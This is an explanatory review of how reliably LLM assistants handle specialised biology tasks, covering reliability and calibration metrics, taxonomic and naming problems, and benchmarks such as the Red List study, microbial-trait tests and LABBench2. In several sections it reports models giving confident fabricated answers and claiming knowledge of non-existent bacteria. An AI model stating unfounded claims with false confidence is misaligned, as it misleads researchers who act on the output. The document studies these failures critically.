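# Reliability of LLM assistants on specialised biological research tasks and how their failures are found

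## What reliability means when an AI model assists biological research

Large language models (LLMs) are computer programs that learn to produce text by training on very large amounts of it. Biologists use them to look up facts about organisms, plan and troubleshoot laboratory work, and analyse the resulting data. Many life scientists now routinely use generative AI, the wider class that includes LLMs, according to *The “creeping normality” of large language models* (Biology Centre of the Czech Academy of Sciences, 2026). It is hard to determine how often the models get this work right in niche areas of biology.

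An LLM assistant is a large language model, with or without tools such as web search, that a researcher questions in ordinary language. An agent is a model that works through a task by itself in many steps, running code and using tools. *AI for Biologists* (Cai, Kleist and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a researcher who wants to know which genes respond to a drug in a single-cell dataset. An agent can plan the analysis, write and run the code, check the results, and come back when the researcher has to decide something. A plain chat model cannot run code. It draws only on text from before a cutoff date and cannot trace an answer to its source, though web search and document retrieval partly fix this. *Quo Vadis?* (Jedlička, 2026) treats assistants and agents as points on a continuum of autonomy, which seems right. The important difference in practice is how much the model does before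 a person looks at the result.

To decide which kinds of problem to include in *LifeSciBench*, a set of test tasks from OpenAI and Tacit Labs, Liu, Ho and colleagues asked practising life scientists which workflows they use most often in applied research. They sorted the replies into seven groups: evidence handling, analysis, design and optimisation, scientific reasoning, validation and operations (which includes troubleshooting), translation towards clinical use, and scientific communication. Such work might include finding the breeding season of a beetle, reading a value off a graph, converting a DNA sequence into the protein it encodes, planning an experiment with its controls, or running statistics on a table of gene activity. A converted sequence is either right or wrong, whereas a plan can be good in several different ways.

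### Capability and reliability

A model is capable of a task if it can do the task at least once. It is reliable if it does the task nearly every time and signals when it cannot. One success therefore shows very little about reliability, as *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) argues, so testers have to repeat the same task. To distinguish capability from reliability, they can use pass@k, which counts a task if the model succeeds at least once in k attempts, and pass^k, which counts it only if all k attempts succeed. If a model has an 80% chance of success on each attempt, it is almost certain to succeed at least once in ten attempts, but the probability that it succeeds all ten times is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%.

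Suppose a biologist who studies a freshwater snail uses a model that is right 8 times out of 10. She asks it for ten possible reasons why her snails stop laying eggs in spring. Eight make sense, and she crosses out the other two. The whole exercise takes ten minutes. Next she has the model assign a function to each of 1,000 snail genes and puts the list straight into her analysis. About 200 of the labels are wrong, and she can't tell which without checking all 1,000, which is the work she wanted to avoid. If she doesn't check, the errors carry over into every dependent step (a step that uses the result of an earlier one).

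Now suppose the model flags 250 of the labels as doubtful, including 150 of the 200 wrong ones. Checking those 250 leaves her with 50 errors in the other 750, a little under 7%. That error rate may or may not be good enough for her purpose, but the flags make the model much more useful without changing its raw accuracy.

Calibration is how well a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. A well-calibrated model should be right 80% of the time when it states 80% confidence. But a model that gave 80% confidence for every one of the snail biologist's 1,000 labels would be perfectly calibrated and still not help her find the 200 bad ones. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) therefore also measure discrimination, which is whether a model's confidence is higher when it succeeds than when it fails.

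Rabanser and colleagues' measure of consistency can distinguish models with the same average success rate. For each task, they compute (2p − 1)², where p is the success rate over repeated runs, and then take the mean across tasks. A model that always succeeds on eight tasks and always fails on two averages 80%, as does a model that succeeds 80% of the time on each of the ten. The first model scores 1 for consistency and the second scores 0.36. A user can learn which tasks not to give the consistent model, but running a task twice is less likely to expose an error that recurs every time than one the erratic model makes only sometimes. Consistency is therefore valuable mainly to users who already have a way of finding out where the failures are.

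A confident tone does not show that an answer is right. According to *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), most wrong answers sound as sure as most right ones. The worst case is fabrication, a confident statement or data file that has no basis in any source or analysis. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that training and testing reward guesses over admissions of uncertainty. For example, if a right answer earns one point and anything else earns nothing, a guess with a one-in-five chance of being right averages 0.2 points, while "I don't know" earns zero. If a wrong answer loses a point, the same guess averages −0.6.

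How much reliability matters depends on who reviews the output. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable as an autonomous system.

### Why specialised biology is hard

AI models have hardly any text to learn from about most species. Zoologists have described more than 1.5 million animal species but study them very unevenly, and this has not changed much. Pollo and Kasumovic (2026), in *Taxonomic Bias Persists in Ecology and Evolution Research Despite Decades of Concern*, classified 1.38 million papers and found that studies of vertebrates were about as prevalent overall as in the early 2000s. Anderson, Lamsdell and colleagues (2026), in *The flounder effect*, sampled 126 marine genera at random and counted the English-language papers on each of their 1,026 species. The most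 common count was one, and more than 80% of the species had fewer than ten papers, while the English sole, a commercial flatfish, had over 4,600.

A little-studied organism is a species with few publications and database entries, unlike the mouse, the fruit fly or the bacterium *E. coli*. Cai and colleagues, writing mainly about models that learn from sequences and cell measurements, note that a model can learn only patterns that appear often in its training data. The same is presumably true of models trained on text. Web search is of limited help because the relevant papers may not exist. Biologists fill such gaps by extrapolating from better-known relatives, which sometimes leads to errors. Anderson and colleagues give the example of turritellid snails, which supposedly live for a year or two and in fully marine water, although some species are exceptions to each generalisation. If an LLM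 answers a question about an obscure snail by describing a well-known relative, the answer will still read well.

Names are a further problem because they change. *A user-centric framework for harmonizing scientific name usage* explains that a species name stands for a hypothesis about where one species ends and another begins. Later research may merge two species or split one. Sometimes the name stays the same but its meaning changes, so a specialist has to decide whether two sources are about the same organism. Unrelated organisms can also share a name. One example from *NCBITaxonomy.jl*, a software package for matching names, is *Io*, which is both a genus of molluscs and a genus of plants in the aster family.

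In April 2024 the International Committee on Taxonomy of Viruses ratified 3,547 new species, nearly a quarter of the 14,690 it then recognised, along with proposals to finish moving species names to a two-part format (*Changes to virus taxonomy and the ICTV Statutes*). A model trained on text from before such a vote has mostly the old names, and a newer model has a mixture because its training text still includes the old papers. Looking up a name in a database may not settle which one is right, because databases differ. *PhyloSophos* compared 6.59 million scientific names across four large reference databases and found only 450,000 in all four. Gene names change too. *HGNChelper* gives the example of *GCN5L2*, which became *KAT2A* after researchers discovered what its protein does.

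Sequences and identifiers must also be exact to the character. A one-letter error that a reader would pass over in ordinary prose can alter the protein a DNA sequence encodes, or make a database identifier lead to a different gene or to nothing. Biologists had this problem long before LLMs. *Gene name errors are widespread in the scientific literature* (Ziemann, Eren and El-Osta, 2016) describes how spreadsheets turn the gene symbol *SEPT2* into "2-Sep" and the identifier 2310009E13 into 2.31E+13. According to the paper, these errors are hard to audit because they arise silently and are scattered among thousands of rows.

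LLMs add another difficulty because they read text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words, rather than letter by letter. Cai and colleagues point out this problem in models built for DNA, where grouping six nucleotides into one token makes a change to a single nucleotide harder to detect. Published papers also contain errors. *Semi-automated fact-checking of nucleotide sequence reagents in biomedical research publications* lists 91 wrongly identified reagents, 65 of them PCR primers, the short pieces of DNA that determine which stretch a reaction copies. Some of the papers with these errors are probably in the training text.

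Finally, an error may surface only after weeks of laboratory work. Bad code often crashes within a minute, but a biologist who orders the wrong sequence waits for delivery, builds the construct, grows the cells, and then has a failed experiment with many possible causes. *New and Redesigned pRS Plasmid Shuttle Vectors* reports a case that did not involve AI. The public sequence of three yeast plasmids, small rings of DNA that carry genes into cells, omitted an insertion of 163 base pairs. With standard primers, the insertion drastically reduced the yield when researchers copied a marker gene. Errors of this sort probably escaped notice because people had drawn the plasmids' maps from the published sequences of their parts, so the maps gave no independent check. *GenoLIB*, a database of plasmid parts, also lists lost time and failed experiments as consequences of such mistakes.

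### The parts of a test

Because checking answers in the laboratory is slow, most testers use a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring method that lets them compare models. A task consists of a question and often an attachment, an input file such as an image, a table or a sequence. Some tasks for agents also require the agent to produce an output file, such as a table of gene activity. Liu and colleagues call an attachment an "artifact", but *BixBench3* (2026), a benchmark for agents in computational biology, uses that word for an output file.

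When a question has only one right answer, testers compare the model's reply with a reference answer. For open-ended questions, experts write a rubric, which is a list of criteria with points. Liu and colleagues divide the points an answer earns by the points available. The mean score averages these shares over all tasks, so partly correct answers get some credit. A task counts as passed if the answer reaches a set threshold (70% of the points in *LifeSciBench*), and the pass rate is the share of tasks passed.

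Two models with the same mean score can have very different pass rates. If one model earns 65% of the points on each of ten tasks, and another earns all the points on five tasks and 30% on the rest, both have a mean score of 65%. At a threshold of 70%, the first has a pass rate of zero and the second 50%. The mean score is probably the better guide for a user who will rework the answer anyway. The pass rate comes closer to how often a user could use the answer as it stands, although an answer that passes with 70% may still contain a fatal mistake.

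Marking takes a lot of expert time, so testers often use an LLM judge, a language model that marks another model's answers or labels its errors. The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, lists scale and consistency as the advantages of automated marking. A consistent judge can still be inaccurate, because one that misreads a criterion may misread it in every answer. Reference answers can also be wrong. Rabanser and colleagues note that a model that confidently gives the right answer will look overconfident if the answer key is wrong.

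A score of, say, 60% is also hard to interpret without knowing how people score on the same tasks. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, observe that such human baselines are often unavailable or inconsistently measured. Readers would want to know whether the people were specialists in the organism or biologists with other specialties, how long they had, and whether they could search the web.

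Contamination occurs when a test's questions or answers are in the model's training data, so the model may answer correctly from memory. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) describes several ways this can happen. Developers may scrape the benchmark's own files from the web, or blog posts and teaching materials that discuss its questions. They may also train on exercises that resemble the test, or deliberately include test items to improve a ranking. Paraphrases and translations count too, so a search for exact matches cannot rule out contamination. Cai and colleagues warn that a high score on a biology test may also reflect recall if proteins in the test have close relatives in the training data.

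The obvious defence is to keep test data away from model developers. PYMNTS, in *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*, reports that the US standards institute NIST announced a programme in July 2026 that does this and includes genomics. The bioinformatician Julio Saez-Rodriguez, interviewed by Allueva y Álava (2026) in *Benchmarking*, gives another reason for independent testing, which is that a developer who builds the model, defines the test and judges the result has a conflict of interest.

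A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so high that it no longer separates them. Akhtar and colleagues require that the top scores be statistically indistinguishable and near the highest level the benchmark appears to allow. They call it stagnation when the top models cluster at a low score, in which case a new kind of model may well pull ahead. Small gaps between scores can be due to chance. On a test of 100 questions, 95% and 92% are hardly different; if one treats the questions as independent draws, the gap would have to be about seven points to stand out from chance. Akhtar and colleagues allow that saturation can mean the task is solved if the benchmark is valid, and in biology that condition matters a great deal.

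### What each kind of evidence can detect

Fixed-answer tests are good at finding gaps in knowledge and mistakes in sequences. They are easy to repeat, so they can also show whether a model changes its answer from one run to the next. They are poor at judging a plan, which has no single right answer. In open-ended tasks, experts can judge a plan by awarding points for a necessary control or a justified recommendation, but an error that nobody foresaw when writing the rubric may not lower the score. If the model gets one question and gives one answer, as in *LifeSciBench*, the test also cannot detect mistakes that develop over a conversation.

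Long agent runs test whether a model can complete a whole piece of work. In *BixBench3*, an agent receives a research objective, guidance on methods and the raw data from a published study, and must do the analysis. Unlike a single question, this can expose an early mistake that spoils later steps, or a mismatch between the plan and the code.

Researchers need trials with people to learn how AI affects its users. In a randomised trial, they assign participants by chance to work with or without AI and compare the outcomes. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) points out that benchmarks cannot support conclusions about the effect on users because they do not randomise participants. A trial can show when a beginner acts on a plausible error or ignores good advice. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) recommends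 recording the number and type of mistakes at each stage as well as whether participants finish. It also advises against seeking statistical power. This approach would give richer descriptions, but a trial with too few participants loses much of the benefit of randomisation.

In an expert audit, specialists check a model's finished work, its conversation records or a benchmark's answer key. Auditors can find problems that no written criterion covers, such as an invented reference or an outdated species name, but their findings don't give an error rate unless they sample at random. Red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a model fail, is even less suited to estimating an error rate because red-teamers adapt to what the model does. They can show that a failure is possible, but not how often an ordinary biologist would encounter it. Developers publish some of this evidence in a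 system card, which reports tests of a model at its release.

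## Tests on little-studied organisms and molecules

The Red List of the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN) gives the extinction risk of more than 169,000 species, many of them obscure. Specialists assess each one, so the list can serve as an answer key. *Evaluating Large Language Models for IUCN Red List Species Information* (Uryu, 2025) used it to test five models on the 21,955 species that the IUCN assessed in 2022 and 2023. About 48% were vertebrates, 45% plants, 6% invertebrates and 1% fungi, so even this sample leans towards the groups biologists know best.

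### The Red List study

Uryu tested GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 3, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B by giving each model only the name of a species.

| Task | Form of the answer | Mean accuracy | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classify the species, from kingdom to family | Multiple choice | 94.9% | GPT-4.1 |
| Name the threats it faces | Any of 12 standard categories | 46.4% | Claude Sonnet 4 (47.5%) |
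| List the countries where it lives | Any of about 195 countries | 45.6% | GPT-4.1 (53.4%) |
| State its Red List category | One category | 27.2% | GPT-4.1 (42.8%) |

The models averaged 98.0% on classification when the wrong options were random and 91.8% when they were close relatives of the right one.

Each species has only one Red List category, so accuracy on that task is the share of exact matches. The main categories run from Least Concern through Near Threatened, Vulnerable and Endangered to Critically Endangered, with Data Deficient for species with too little data to place. A program that always named the most common category would score 32.2%. GPT-4.1 beat this baseline, but the models' average of 27.2% is below it, contrary to Uryu's statement that the models beat it.

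The counts do not support Uryu's other conclusion, that most wrong answers were only one category away from the right one, which would mean that the models had learned the scale but not its exact thresholds. The models gave 109,755 answers, so an accuracy of 27.2% leaves about 80,000 errors. The confusions the paper highlights, between Endangered and Vulnerable and between Near Threatened and Least Concern, add up to fewer than 7,000. Some of the other errors may be "null" answers, which the instructions allowed when a model could not determine the category and which exact matching would presumably count as wrong.

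The country scores are precision, the share of a model's answers that are right, and recall, the share of the right answers that it gives. If a snail lives in Peru and Ecuador and a model lists Peru, Chile and Bolivia, precision is one third and recall is one half. Uryu reports a mean precision of 23.4%, which is the basis for the finding that 77% of predicted countries were wrong. This mean is taken over species, so a species from one island counts as much as one from fifty countries.

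Mean recall was only 20.5%, which does not fit Uryu's description of this result as over-prediction, because a model that lists too many countries should find most of the right ones. The 45.6% accuracy is harder to explain. It supposedly gives partial credit for overlap between the model's list and the correct one, but the usual measures of overlap cannot average more than about 22% at this precision and recall. The rate of perfect lists was 20.4%, almost the same as recall. That is possible only if nearly every imperfect list contained no correct country, which seems very unlikely for widespread species. The scoring or the reporting probably contains a mistake, which may also affect the 77%.

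The threat scores contradict each other. Uryu reports that 90.3% of answers included at least one correct threat, but that mean recall was 2.9%. With 12 threat categories, one correct threat gives a recall of at least one twelfth, so the mean would have to be at least 7.5%. The reported precision of 4.2% also looks wrong, because an answer with one correct threat and the reported average of 1.7 false ones would have a precision of about a third. Uryu's scoring code had both a strict and a lenient way of matching threat names, so the figures may come from different versions. The threat scores need to be recomputed before anyone can rely on them.

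The figures for classification and status look more reliable, and they show a bias towards well-studied groups. The 6.5-point advantage of vertebrates over invertebrates comes from classification alone (95.6% against 89.1%). On status, the models scored 35% for vertebrates and 19.3% for plants. Among vertebrates, they did best on the status of mammals, at 50.8%, compared with 33.5% for amphibians. Classification scores within vertebrates do not follow this pattern, however, as the models did best on amphibians and worst on birds. After Uryu accounted for the model and the task, a species' broad group explained only 2.1% of the variation in accuracy.

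### The claim of an architectural limit

Uryu attributes the gap between the models' results on classification and on conservation status to "inherent architectural constraints", because all five models showed it. In this view, language models retrieve facts well but cannot apply the numerical criteria that separate Red List categories.

The experiment did not test whether the models could apply the IUCN criteria, because it gave them only the species' names. IUCN assessors work from data on population declines and range size. With only a name, a model could remember a published assessment or guess. A specialist without references would also get many of these species wrong. A better test would give a model the assessors' data and ask it to apply the criteria.

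The design also favoured the classification task, the only one in multiple-choice form. Rayeed, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?*, measured how much difference this format can make. They gave photographs of organisms to vision-language models, which accept images as well as text, and asked for the common name. The models averaged 64.5% with four options and 3.9% on the same photographs without options. Guessing accounts for 25 points of the higher score, but most of the difference must come from models recognising names they could not produce. The effect may well be smaller for text questions about families and orders, but some of Uryu's 68-point gap is probably due to the format.

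Uryu left out models specialised in reasoning, such as o3 and o4-mini, and turned off Grok 3's web search. Both decisions make sense in a study of what models remember, but they rule out conclusions about what the technology can do. All five models share the same basic architecture, so the study could not compare architectures. GPT-4.1's lead of almost 16 points over the average on status suggests that models had room to improve without a new architecture. Uryu attributes the results for fungi to scarce training data.

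No one seems to have published a rerun of the study on 2026 models. The scores therefore describe what models from 2024 and 2025 could recall, and the status score in particular may be well out of date.

### Microbial traits

Bacteria offer a cleaner test of recall because many of their traits have only a few possible values. In *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment*, Münch, Safaei and colleagues (2026) evaluated up to 57 models per experiment. For the main test, they asked 31 models, which had no access to web search or databases, about ten traits of 3,876 microbial species. The models had to choose one of the listed values and could not decline to answer.

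Raw accuracy would be misleading here. If 90 out of 100 species do not form spores, a model that always answers "no" is right 90% of the time. Münch and colleagues therefore used balanced accuracy, which measures accuracy separately for each true value and averages the results. The model that always answers "no" gets 100% on the species that do not form spores and 0% on those that do, so its balanced accuracy is 50%.

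On average, the models scored 89.8% on spore formation but only 53.0% on biofilm formation, the ability of cells to build a shared layer on a surface. For a yes-or-no trait, 53% is hardly better than guessing. The models also did poorly on Gram staining, a standard dye test that divides most bacteria into two groups, mainly because they misjudged species that stain variably. The best models averaged 74% to 77% across all traits. Larger models generally did better, but no model was best on every trait.

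GPT-4.1-nano, a small model, scored highest on cell shape, with 91.7%, mainly because it gave the listed shape for *Streptomyces*, a genus of soil bacteria that most other models described as rod-shaped. This is a single convention applied to many species, so the score depends heavily on the answer key and is weak evidence of the model's general knowledge of cell shape.

### Whether confidence tracks accuracy

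Münch and colleagues also asked the models to rate how much they knew about each species. Balanced accuracy was 72.6% where a model rated its knowledge as limited, 76.2% for moderate and 79.7% for extensive. The trend is statistically clear, so the ratings carry information. But a seven-point difference is small for a user who wants to know which answers to check, and the models were still wrong about a fifth of the time when they rated their knowledge as extensive.

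These ratings are words rather than percentages, so they cannot show whether a model is strictly well calibrated. They can show whether it is more accurate on species it rates as better known (discrimination), which varied by trait. For the best model on each trait, keeping only the species it rated as extensively known raised balanced accuracy from 79.4% to 90.9% on whether a species causes plant disease. It made almost no difference for motility and lowered accuracy on tolerance of extreme environments by seven points.

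The largest gain was in Gram staining, from 69.5% to 98.1%, but this may be partly an artefact. Balanced accuracy treats Gram-variable species as a separate category. If the filter removed nearly all of them, the score would rise sharply even if the model was no better on the remaining species. Münch and colleagues also chose the best model for each trait after seeing the results, which tends to inflate such figures.

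They then filled gaps in the data with the models' labels, keeping only those for species where a model had rated its own knowledge as extensive. They checked a sample against the literature with the help of an LLM agent that could search the web. Of the 26 high-confidence labels with a clear result, 21 (81%) were correct, though with so few cases the true rate could be about 60% to 90%. Most of the mistakes were about cell shape, where the models had given a species the shape typical of its genus.

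*The unacknowledged co-author* (Postacchini, Pacheco-Ruiz and colleagues, 2026), an opinion paper on plant chemistry, argues that models answer with equal confidence whether a compound is familiar or obscure. A model that sounds equally sure in all its ordinary answers can still give somewhat useful confidence ratings when asked for them, but most users never ask.

### Two hundred bacteria that do not exist

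Münch and colleagues invented 200 names of bacteria, 50 of each of four kinds, to test whether models indicate when they lack knowledge. The four kinds were pairs of English words, such as "Amber Field"; Latin-sounding names, such as *Solispira lumina*; real genera with invented species names, such as *Mycobacterium ferrum*; and invented genera with real species names, such as *Temporibacter coli*. None of these bacteria exist, so any claim to know about one is wrong.

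The models only rated their knowledge of each bacterium as limited, moderate or extensive, or answered "NA" if they did not recognise the name. They did not have to describe the bacteria. Across all answers, the 57 models claimed some knowledge in 34% and gave "NA" in 66%. GPT-5-nano claimed knowledge of 0.5% of the names and GPT-5 of 2.5%, while Llama 3.2 3B, a very small model, claimed knowledge of 92%.

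Counting "limited" as a fabrication is rather strict, because a cautious model might use it for a name it has never seen. Münch and colleagues' project website, *Assessing LLM Knowledge Calibration for Microbial Taxonomy*, also gives results that count only claims of moderate or extensive knowledge. The leading models made such claims for at most 0.5% of the names, and the weakest for about 65%. The gap between good and bad models therefore exists whether or not "limited" counts as a fabrication.

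Münch and colleagues compared three versions of the question on a few models and found that letting models say they did not know usually made little difference. The shortest version had no "NA" option, the next added one, and the longest also defined each level of knowledge in detail. Llama 3 8B claimed knowledge of 98% of the invented names without the option and 97.5% with it. Its rate fell to 74% only with the detailed definitions. Larger models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Haiku claimed knowledge of 1.5% of the names even without the option, presumably because they declined anyway.

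A model that answered "NA" to everything would get a perfect score on invented names, so results on real species matter as well. GPT-5-nano, the top scorer, gave "NA" for about twice as many real species as most other models, so some of its success may come from a general tendency to answer "NA". GPT-4o-mini, by contrast, rated its knowledge as extensive for 1,391 real species, compared with 111 for GPT-4. GPT-4's ratings also followed the number of Google results for a species much more closely than GPT-4o-mini's did (rank correlations of 0.70 and 0.36).

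### Naming organisms in photographs

Rayeed and colleagues' benchmark, Bio-VQA, has 1.86 million questions, of which 890,000 require a model to name the organism in a photograph. These questions use 100,000 images of 3,403 species from ten groups, including arachnids and mosses. For each image, the model has to give the phylum, class, order and so on down to the species.

Accuracy fell from 72.5% for the phylum to 54.5% for the class, 38.2% for the family, 24.7% for the genus and 12.3% for the full scientific name. The phylum score makes the models look better than they are, because half the images show chordates, the phylum that includes all vertebrates. A program that ignored the images and always answered "Chordata" would get 50%, and three of the 18 models scored lower than that. Always answering with the most common species would get only 0.5% of the scientific names right.

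Accuracy declines partly because there are far more possible answers at the level of species than of phylum, and because some species look alike in photographs, so the decline does not measure only how little models know about obscure species. BioCLIP-2, a model built to identify organisms, named 54.4% of the species correctly, compared with 26.9% for the best general model, which shows that the images contain more information than the general models used. However, BioCLIP-2 had two advantages: its developers trained it on the collection that the test images come from, and it chose from a fixed list of names.

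Rayeed and colleagues also report that larger models improve mostly at coarse ranks, which is true in percentage points. When InternVL3 went from 8 billion to 38 billion parameters, its class score rose by 18.7 points and its species score by 6.5. But the species score grew more in proportion, by about half, compared with a little over a third for the class score. It is therefore too early to conclude that size does not help with fine distinctions.

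A model that calls a cougar *Felis concolor* has identified the animal but used an outdated name for *Puma concolor*. The main scores require an exact match and would count this as an error, so Rayeed and colleagues also calculated a score that accepts synonyms. Some of the "common names" in the reference data were Swedish, Danish or Norwegian, and the team had to replace them with English ones. In 2022, the source database had also moved Squamata, the group that contains lizards and snakes, from order to class. This left reptiles without an order, so the benchmark omits that question for them.

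All 18 models were open-weight (anyone can download them), and the largest had 38 billion parameters. They answered without written reasoning and had one attempt at each question. The scores are weak evidence of how the leading commercial models would perform.

### Rare molecules

The same problem occurs with metabolites, the small molecules that cells make and break down. Databases hold long entries for the familiar ones and very little for most of the rest. In *MetaBench*, Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested 25 models on about 8,000 metabolite questions. Low identification numbers in the Human Metabolome Database usually belong to older entries with more information, so the researchers could use the numbers to sort compounds by how well documented they are.

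GPT-oss-20b answered 63.5% of multiple-choice questions correctly for the best-documented group of compounds, which had an average of 237 recorded attributes each. Accuracy fell with each less-documented group, to 58.0%, 50.5%, 47.7% and 40.0%, the last for compounds with an average of 63 attributes. Guessing would give 25%. Each group had about 200 questions, so the drop of 23.5 points is far too large to be chance. However, these results are for one fairly small model. The groups may also differ in which attributes the questions covered, since sparse entries have fewer to choose from.

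In another MetaBench task, models wrote descriptions of biochemical pathways, and a program scored how similar each text was in meaning to an expert's version. The best model got 83.5 out of 100. The smallest, with 270 million parameters, got 81.3, although it had scored 13.6% on the multiple-choice questions, which is worse than guessing. Lu and colleagues conclude that models do well at generating text, but a more cautious reading is that this score does not distinguish knowledgeable descriptions from ones that merely sound right.

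Postacchini and colleagues describe how this could affect a chemist who has the masses of many molecules from a strawberry extract and has to identify each one. They say LLMs too often suggest compounds that are common in the literature, such as rutin and catechin. For a rare pigment that is largely missing from the databases, a model may name a specific structure based only on the mass and the plant. If the chemist accepts a wrong structure, the error carries over into the account of the plant's metabolism. Postacchini and colleagues made no measurements and rely on MetaBench, which shows that accuracy falls for poorly documented compounds but does not show that the wrong answers lean towards well-known ones.

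*FuncFetch* (Smith, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) provides better evidence for such a pull. GPT-4 read thousands of papers on plant enzymes and recorded which enzyme acts on which substance in which species. Some entries listed human, mouse or rat enzymes, although the papers never mentioned those animals. This happened in 0% to 1% of entries for enzyme families found mostly in plants, and in 3% to 7% for families that also occur widely outside plants, such as peroxidases.

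Moghe, Zimić-Sheen and colleagues (2026), in *Reimagining plant science training in the era of generative artificial intelligence*, attribute the false entries to bias in the training data. The difference between the enzyme families fits this explanation, because much more has been written about human and rat versions of the widespread enzymes. The model was given the right paper but sometimes still answered from its training data.

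### Why models fail and what search repairs

Scarce text is probably the main cause, and MetaBench's steady decline is the clearest evidence for it. The bacterial results fit this explanation less well. Münch and colleagues found that accuracy on each of the three largest phyla in their data was within one point of the average, so the models did not do better on phyla with more species in the test data. Accuracy varied more within a phylum. In Actinomycetota, the models averaged 92% on the order Bifidobacteriales and 74% on the order Kitasatosporales. Kitasatosporales includes the well-known genus *Streptomyces*, and the dispute over its cell shape may account for part of the low score.

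Outdated and confusing names cause some errors. Claude 3.5 Sonnet overrated the hazard of *Brucella cytisi*, a species that taxonomists had recently moved from *Ochrobactrum* to *Brucella*, a genus known for pathogens. Models also disagreed most about how much they knew when a species had a new name or an unusual spelling. But none of these studies reports what share of errors names cause. Comparing Bio-VQA's exact-match scores with its scores that accept synonyms would give an estimate for photographs.

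Failure to admit ignorance looks like the easiest of the three causes to fix. By 2025 the best models almost never claimed to know an invented bacterium. But recognising an unfamiliar name is easier than recognising a false belief about a real species. The models that rated their knowledge as extensive and were wrong a fifth of the time had failed to recognise their false beliefs, so an "NA" option would not have helped them.

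Web search prevents some of these errors. In a narrow test of database retrieval, Lu and colleagues gave models a compound's identifier in one database and asked for its identifier in another. Without search, no model got more than 1% right. With it, five models got between 20% and 41% right, and GPT-5 did best. Lu and colleagues suggest that synonyms and chemical variants cause some of the errors, because one name can correspond to several database entries. The answer key came from a dedicated conversion table, which would be the obvious tool for this task.

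Researchers can also use databases to find errors after extraction. Smith and colleagues looked up every extracted species in a taxonomic database, so they could filter out humans and rats automatically. The filter cannot detect an entry that names the right plant but the wrong substance, so they still recommend checking by hand.

Neither database lookup nor confidence filtering helps where no data have been recorded. A model with access to the Red List could look up the category of any species in Uryu's test, but the list covers only about 2% of the estimated 8 million species. Münch and colleagues ran into the same limit when they applied their confidence filter to 15,256 poorly documented microbes. More than a fifth of these had no label for spore formation, yet the filter produced new labels for only 253 species, counting every trait.

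## Automatically marked tests of laboratory and literature skills

Biologists also use models for practical tasks, such as finding the paper that reports a measurement or planning how to put a gene into a plasmid. LAB-Bench, which the research organisation FutureHouse released in 2024, was an early benchmark for such tasks. Every question was multiple choice, with DNA sequences included in the question text and figures shown on their own rather than inside a paper. This format was easy to mark and suited the models of the time, most of which could not search the web or open files. By late 2025, some parts of LAB-Bench were nearly saturated, and models had passed the human score on its cloning questions.

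*LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, 2026) is a harder successor. Its questions have no answer options, and the model often has to find the source or sequence itself.

### The tasks in LABBench2

LABBench2 has about 1,900 tasks. The 201 questions about figures and tables each appear three times, with different amounts of material, so there are about 1,500 distinct questions.

Paid biologists who had a PhD or were working towards one wrote most of the questions. They had to make sure that each question could be answered only from its intended source. A question about a figure, for example, must not be answerable from the paper's text. Other biologists then reviewed and revised the questions over several rounds. For the sequence questions, a biologist on the team wrote 20 templates, and a program filled each with 20 different sequences or sets of data. This method tests one skill many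 times with little extra work, but a flaw in a template would affect 20 questions.

Edison Scientific, the company behind the benchmark, builds AI agents for research. The scores below are the best for each kind of task on its public leaderboard, *LABBench2*. The company last updated the leaderboard on 23 March 2026, according to its *Benchmarks*.

| What the model has to do | Tasks | Best score |
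|---|---|---|
| Find a clinical trial record and answer from it | 120 | 93.3% |
| Find a patent and answer from it | 121 | 90.9% |
| Explain why experts excluded a study from a review | 150 | 90.0% |
| Find a paper and answer from its text | 168 | 85.1% |
| Find a paper and read one of its tables | 100 | 70.0% |
| Name the error planted in a laboratory protocol | 125 | 61.6% |
| Look up an entry in a biological database | 86 | 45.3% |
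| Analyse or design DNA and protein sequences | 400 | 44.2% |
| Find a paper and read one of its figures | 101 | 42.6% |
| Find a paper and answer from its supplementary files | 125 | 36.8% |
| Design a complete cloning experiment | 14 | 35.7% |

Laurent and colleagues chose the databases by having an LLM record where the researchers behind 1,000 recent biology preprints got or deposited their data. With additions from the team's experts, this produced 43 sources. The questions ask for obscure entries so that a model cannot answer from memory. This seems to work, since GPT-5.2 without tools got 7% of these questions right in the original test and 6% in a rerun described in Inspect Evals' *LABBench2*, part of a public collection of AI tests.

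For the protocol questions, biologists took laboratory procedures from public collections or their own work and changed one detail, such as the temperature of a step. The change had to ruin the experiment. The model gets the altered procedure and a description of the failed result, and has to name the error responsible. It may give only one answer, so it cannot list every step that might be wrong.

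Real troubleshooting is harder in one respect, because nobody knows in advance that the protocol contains exactly one decisive error. The cause may instead be a bad reagent or a handling mistake. The test also does not measure whether a model would notice the error unprompted, as it would need to if a biologist asked only for help scaling up a flawed procedure.

The questions about excluded studies have a similar limitation. They come from 100 systematic reviews, which gather and weigh the evidence on one research question. The model is told that experts rejected a certain study and must give their reason, so it does not have to decide whether the study is unsuitable. The reviews are freely available and give the reasons for exclusion, so a model with web search may have found some of the answers instead of working them out. The 90% is therefore weak evidence of scientific judgement.

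When the answer is in words or numbers, an LLM judge compares it with the reference answer. Inspect Evals repeated six parts of the benchmark with GPT-5.2 and used Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge for the four parts that need one. The judge refused to mark 9 of the 168 answers about papers, and the rerun left these out of the score. Every score came within four points of the original. This agreement shows that the scores are repeatable, but it is not evidence that the reference answers are right, because both runs used the same ones.

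### Checking a design by simulation

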